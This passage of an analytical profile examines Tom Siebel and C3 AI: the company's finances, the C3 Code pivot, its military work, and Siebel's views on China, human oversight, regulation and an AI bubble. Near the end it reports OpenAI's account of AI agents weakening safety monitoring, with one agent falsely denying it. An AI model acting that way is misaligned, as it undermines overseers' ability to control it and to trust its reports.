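By 3 June he had also bought 6.17 million new shares from C3 at $11.16 each, for about $69 million. This was a stronger commitment than buying from another shareholder, because the company got the cash. In C3 AI's *Turnaround on track* (2026), published in September, Siebel cited a $76 million increase in the company's cash balance that quarter as a sign of progress, but about $69 million of the increase came from his own share purchase.

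Operations brought in $2.1 million of cash that quarter, and revenue was steady at $52.4 million, but C3 still had an operating loss of $36.2 million, excluding share-based pay. The company probably made up most of the difference by collecting on older bills, which it can't do indefinitely.

### C3 Code

C3 launched C3 Code in April 2026. A user describes an application in ordinary language, and several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) build it from the organisation's data, including the data connections, predictive models, security controls and screens. The manager of the chemical plant could in principle ask for a weekly list of pumps worth repairing and get a working program without hiring C3's engineers or his own.

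On 2 December Siebel announced that C3 Code "is the product". C3 has folded its older platform and applications into it and no longer sells them separately, according to Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast as it shifts to new C3 Code business* (2026). Prices start at $1,000 a month for any number of users, and customers pay more as their applications use more computing power.

This is hard to reconcile with Siebel's old argument that customers have to buy applications because they fail at building them. He can answer that they failed because they had to assemble dozens of parts themselves, and that C3 Code comes with the parts already joined. C3 was also selling tools for building applications in 2020, alongside finished ones. But if language models have made building much easier, customers may be able to do it with coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, without C3. The company's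 best defence is probably its experience with pumps, meters and old databases, which general tools lack, though the value of that experience is not yet clear.

C3's new pricing replaces large contracts with small payments, which cuts sales at first. Siebel faced the same problem at Siebel Systems. C3's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $21.9 million lower than a year earlier. At the starting price, it would need about 7,300 new customers to make that up, or fewer if they use the software heavily. Siebel compared the approach to that of Snowflake and Databricks, two data companies that charge by use. Ehsan (2026) reported in *C3.ai Stock Plunges 19% After Hours as It Pulls Its Full-Year Forecast* that Siebel called the old C3 "a high-value, low-volume business". Siebel said C3 Code was already bringing in revenue, but C3 did not disclose how much or from how many customers.

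Total revenue for the quarter was $53.2 million, down from $75.1 million a year earlier. This was within C3's forecast, and the loss was smaller than analysts had expected. But the company withdrew its full-year forecast of $210 million to $240 million, saying that the change of model made results harder to predict. It expects $47 million to $57 million in the current quarter. If revenue falls in the middle of that range and stays there the following quarter, the year's total will be about $210 million, the bottom of the old forecast. Reaching the top would have required a sudden jump in sales.

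C3's shares fell 34.5 per cent after it withdrew its full-year guidance, from $10.97 on 2 December to $7.19 the next day, according to EconoTimes' *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance as SueWallSt Investigates Potential Claims* (2026). A law firm began inviting shareholders to report their losses, though it had filed no complaint by 4 December. At $7.19, the shares were 83 per cent below the flotation price, and those Siebel had bought for $69 million in the spring were worth about $44 million.

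## How C3's business shaped what Siebel says about AI

As C3's revenue fell, the US government became a more important customer. Federal, defence and aerospace customers made up 55 per cent of C3's bookings in the quarter to January 2026, up from 45 per cent in the quarter before, according to SiliconANGLE. Bookings are the value of the contracts a company signs in a period, much of which becomes revenue only later. That 55 per cent also includes civilian agencies, so the armed forces' share of C3's revenue could be well under half. C3's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in September, lists new agreements with the Marine Corps, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

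### Predicting failures in aircraft

C3's best-known military product uses each aircraft's sensor readings and maintenance records to predict which parts are likely to fail soon, as the software in the chemical plant example did for pumps. The maintenance crew can then order a replacement and fit it when the aircraft is due to be on the ground anyway. Without a warning, the part might fail at a base that has no spare, and the aircraft would stand idle until one arrived.

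C3 had built such a system for the Air Force by December 2020. In May 2025 the Air Force raised the ceiling on C3's contract from $100 million to $450 million, though it may spend much less than that.

In a 2024 interview with Runtime, *C3 AI's Tom Siebel, on a troubling AI request from DC*, Siebel said that one of C3's systems could put 25 per cent more aircraft in the air on any given day. He didn't specify the aircraft or the baseline. If 60 of a fleet's 100 aircraft were fit to fly, a 25 per cent increase would bring that to 75, so the software would have to return 15 of the 40 grounded aircraft to service. That is conceivable if most of the 40 are waiting for parts, but not if most are in long overhauls, which better predictions can't shorten much.

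Siebel's figure is a claim about a product his own company sells, and it can't describe the Air Force as a whole, because the share of its aircraft fit to fly fell in both fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024. Ageing aircraft and scarce spare parts explain much of that fall, and C3's software may have kept it from being worse. A fair test would compare similar squadrons with and without the software.

C3 also works on "contested logistics" (moving supplies while an enemy attacks the routes) and on dashboards for Special Operations Command. Siebel listed these at a conference run by MIT Technology Review, according to Hi-Network's *Q&A* (2023).

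### War with China

Siebel described AI as a war before C3 went public. In August 2019, he argued in Yahoo Finance's *'We Are at War with China' Over Cyber Technology, Says Tom Siebel* (2019) that investors worried about the trade war should be watching AI instead. He expanded on this the following July in *Valley veteran Tom Siebel aims for a three-peat with AI* (2020). He said China was putting tens of billions of dollars into AI and did not feel bound by the ethical limits the West observed, which "in a funny way" gave it an advantage. That December he told Kahn that the incoming Biden administration should commit more resources to AI for the military and the intelligence agencies.

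C3 refuses to do business in China, although Siebel had sold there at Oracle and Siebel Systems. In the July interview, he said that Chinese customers would use the technology unethically and that the Chinese state sanctioned the theft of intellectual property. The refusal is some evidence that he means what he says, because he believed C3 could have sold plenty there. But it probably cost C3 less than that suggests. American intelligence agencies would be unlikely to welcome a supplier that sold the same software in China, and fear of theft is an ordinary commercial reason to stay out of a market.

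C3 stood to gain from the military spending he recommended. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and many people with nothing to sell agree with it. A better objection is to the idea of a war. If China's lack of scruples is an advantage and defeat is unacceptable, then every ethical limit on American AI looks like a handicap, including the ones Siebel wants to keep. He hasn't explained how the United States could keep its limits and be sure of winning.

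He was also less worried about the outcome than he sounded. In the same July interview he bet that the Chinese system would crumble "like the Soviet Union did", because it needed economic growth and didn't have it. This is an odd forecast from someone who was asking Washington to spend more to keep up, although a declining rival can still be dangerous.

### A human "in the loop"

In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. Siebel told Kahn that C3 had no objection to supplying the US military as long as a human remained "in the loop". He didn't define the phrase, which usually means that a system may recommend an action but a person has to approve it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it.

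Aircraft maintenance easily meets this condition, because the software flags a part and a mechanic has time to inspect it before deciding whether to replace it. Approval means much less when decisions come quickly. An officer whose system proposes 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, and may approve nearly all of them because he has no way to check. He would then be formally in the loop, but the machine would be making most of the decisions. A useful rule would also have to specify how much time and information the person needs.

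Even so, Siebel's condition is stricter than American policy. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

It is unclear which applications C3 would refuse. The website Runtime asked Siebel whether the company prohibits customers from using its technology for facial recognition or weapons targeting. In the published answer, which Runtime condensed, he said that C3 turns down applications it finds ethically troubling, then moved on to an example from personnel management.

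### The requests he says C3 refused

The example was a request from an under-secretary of one of the armed services for software to decide whom to assign to which job and whom to promote. Siebel told Runtime that the service would "remain unnamed", but he had already identified it as the Army at the 2023 conference. He said there that the system would have covered about a million and a half people, including reserves. He said C3 could have built it in about six months, but he advised the Army against it. He told the under-secretary that the answer to any question would be "white, male, went to West Point", the Army's academy for officers.

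To illustrate his reasoning, imagine 200 equally able officers, half of them from West Point. In the past, promotion boards chose 30 of the West Point graduates and 15 of the others. A program that learns from those records will accurately reflect the boards' decisions, giving a West Point graduate a 30 per cent chance of promotion and anyone else 15 per cent. But if the Army then gives its next 45 promotions to the officers with the highest scores, and nothing else in the records separates them, West Point graduates will get all 45, where the boards gave them 30.

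Deleting the college's name from the records wouldn't necessarily help. If West Point graduates tend to get certain first postings, the program can learn to favour those postings instead. Real records also contain differences in performance, which would soften the effect, but the people who rate performance may share the boards' preferences.

Siebel overstated the result, since most of the Army is enlisted and West Point has no bearing on a sergeant's promotion. A more serious problem with his argument is that refusing the software leaves the boards in charge, and by his own account the bias came from them. Software is in some ways easier to check than a board. An auditor can change only the college in an officer's record, from "West Point" to another, and see whether the score changes. Siebel's argument is a good reason not to let a program trained on past promotions make the decision, but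 a weaker reason not to use one to find out how biased past decisions were.

He also had a commercial reason to refuse. At the conference, he said he had told the under-secretary that they would end up reading about themselves on the front page of the New York Times and testifying before Congress.

The other request was to identify "extremists" in the US population. Siebel told Runtime that it came up in a conversation with someone near the very top of the government. In the 2023 version, the official handed the meeting over to a civilian adviser with a doctorate in behavioural psychology, who made the request. Siebel objected that nobody had said what an extremist was, asked whether it meant white Christian men, and said he was the wrong person to ask. This was a change from 2001, when Siebel Systems began selling software to help agencies find terrorists before they struck. Terrorism is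 a crime with a legal definition, but a government can stretch "extremist" to cover its opponents.

Siebel is the only source for both stories. His two tellings mostly agree, but that doesn't corroborate them. He named no official in either story, and his belief that "the next guy in the door said yes" to the second request is a guess.

At the conference Siebel distinguished between AI applied to machines and AI applied to people. He saw no ethical problem with AI that deals with pressure, temperature and torque, but he saw trouble wherever AI meets "sociology". This puts C3's main business in the category he considers unproblematic. The distinction works for bias, since a pump has no race or sex, but it doesn't settle every ethical question about a machine, because software that keeps a bomber flying contributes to whatever the bomber does.

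### Laws, agencies and SB 1047

"If government does not regulate, we will be sorry," Siebel said in October 2020 (Moore, 2020, *This A.I. CEO says if governments don't regulate technology*). He worried about bias, criminal punishment and military action. That December, he told Kahn that the Biden administration should set guidelines for AI companies, and that companies needed rules on using personal information to train AI.

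Four years later he attacked California's SB 1047, one of the most ambitious American attempts to regulate AI. The bill would have held developers of models that cost at least $100 million to develop accountable for catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or the shutdown of critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to report on safety and build in a way to switch their models off. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models. Siebel called this "just whacked" in Fortune's *Tom Siebel: AI models are too complex for regulators* (2024). He said the board would take "approximately forever" to decide whether a model was safe, and that officials could never understand systems that baffled their own developers.

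Erik Mebust, a spokesman for the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that developers wouldn't need approval for a model from the board or any other regulator. Developers would report their own compliance to the state's attorney general. The board would approve guidance, rules for outside auditors and changes to the definition of a covered model. So the bill didn't include the procedure that Siebel had complained would cause delay.

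Siebel's argument about complexity is stronger, but regulators often approve things that nobody fully understands. They license medicines whose workings are partly unknown, because trials can show whether patients recover and what side effects they suffer. AI models are harder to test, since people use them in ways the testers never thought of. That limits what a test can prove, but it doesn't justify having no regulator. Siebel also told Runtime that nobody could inspect the "millions of algorithms" that companies produce each year, though very few models cost $100 million in 2024. He accused executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman of "lying through their teeth" when they asked for regulation.

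He wanted new laws, enforced by the existing courts and the Department of Justice. The laws would make it illegal to publish AI models that could facilitate crimes, endanger public health on a large scale, interfere in democratic processes or collect users' personal information. This seems consistent with his position in 2020, when he asked for regulation and guidelines but not an agency.

The details of Siebel's position are harder to reconcile. A court would have to judge the same inexplicable models. It could avoid this problem by punishing only harm that had already happened, but Siebel's ban covers models that *could* facilitate a crime, which includes almost any capable language model. He warned that SB 1047 would "criminalize science", yet his own proposal would expose far more developers to prosecution. SB 1047 also relied largely on the attorney general to enforce it in court, so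 without the board it would have been close to what he said he wanted.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, nine days after Siebel's remarks appeared. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were.

The bill would have cost C3 little directly, because C3 doesn't train large language models. C3 had some interest in sparing its suppliers new burdens, but that connection to its business is much weaker than the one between military spending and its sales.

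Siebel was more confident about language models when he was describing his own product. A month after telling Fortune that nobody knew how they worked, he told an audience at Illinois that C3's system was "hallucination-free", meaning it didn't make things up, Adams reported. He said this was because C3 had "turned the temperature down to zero". The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At zero it always picks the most likely word, which makes its answers more consistent but not more accurate. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, users will tend to get the same wrong answer every time. C3 had also kept the model from accessing customers' data directly, which does help prevent leaks. Siebel said intelligence agencies and the Air Force were among the users.

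### Privacy

Siebel calls privacy a fundamental human right and wants a "right to be forgotten". He told Runtime that a social media company should have to erase a person's records within 24 hours of a request, and that the government should jail its chief executive if it failed to do so. "You only have to do that one time," he said. The rule would affect companies such as Meta and Google but would barely affect C3, which mostly works with data its customers already hold.

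The European Union has had a similar right for years. Companies normally have a month to respond, and there are exceptions, such as for free expression and for records they are legally required to keep. A 24-hour rule without exceptions would let a fraudster erase the evidence against him. Europe also relies mainly on national data protection authorities to enforce the right, so it is an awkward model for someone who wants laws without agencies.

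### Mealworms and the bubble

In the October 2024 talk at Illinois, Siebel dismissed the fear of sentient computers. He said one might exist some day, but he didn't expect it soon. His largest training cluster, he said, might use 20,000 processors, cost $200 million and draw 20 megawatts, yet have the intellectual capacity of "a mealworm" compared with a human brain, which has 100 trillion connections. He mocked the idea that a smart refrigerator would take over the house like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

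The mealworm comparison has aged badly, because counting connections turned out to be a poor guide to what a machine can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that publicly available models could, half the time, complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This doesn't show that any model is sentient, and Siebel may still be right about that. But HAL is frightening because it disobeys its crew, which a machine can do without being sentient. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

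Siebel told Confino (2024), in *Silicon Valley CEO warns 'absolutely there's a bubble' in AI valuations*, that nobody would be surprised if OpenAI "disappeared next Monday" and that no person or company would notice a difference. Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models in its Copilot assistant, could choose from about ten others. This view suits C3 because its software is designed to work with whichever model a customer prefers, and such software becomes more valuable as models become more interchangeable.

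He was partly right. By late 2026 Anthropic and Google had models about as good as OpenAI's, and most business customers could have switched. But switching takes work, and a great many people would notice if OpenAI vanished. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November.

His warning of a bubble is harder to judge because he put no date on it. He told Runtime that a correction was certain but might be three years away. OpenAI was still losing more than a dollar for every dollar it took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, so the worry about its finances remains. Siebel said that Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmakers Nvidia and TSMC, and his own company were not overvalued. He told Confino that C3 was "a bargain", but its shares have since lost more than two thirds of their value.

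By early 2026 he sounded much more impressed. In the Hoover Institution conversation, he told Condoleezza Rice that the past year might have brought as much innovation in computer science as the previous 60 years. He had already said in 2024 that generative AI "changes everything", so his emphasis had shifted more than his opinion. He now talked less about inflated valuations and more about what the models could do, such as giving a farmer instructions in any language for drilling a well or delivering a breech baby.

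Rice also asked whether there were any warning signs. Siebel mentioned the "demons" that people associate with AI but didn't describe any, and he didn't bring up bias, privacy or China. He praised limited government and suggested that AI could run Medicare, Medicaid and other benefit programmes, for which C3 also sells software, at a fraction of the cost and with much less fraud.
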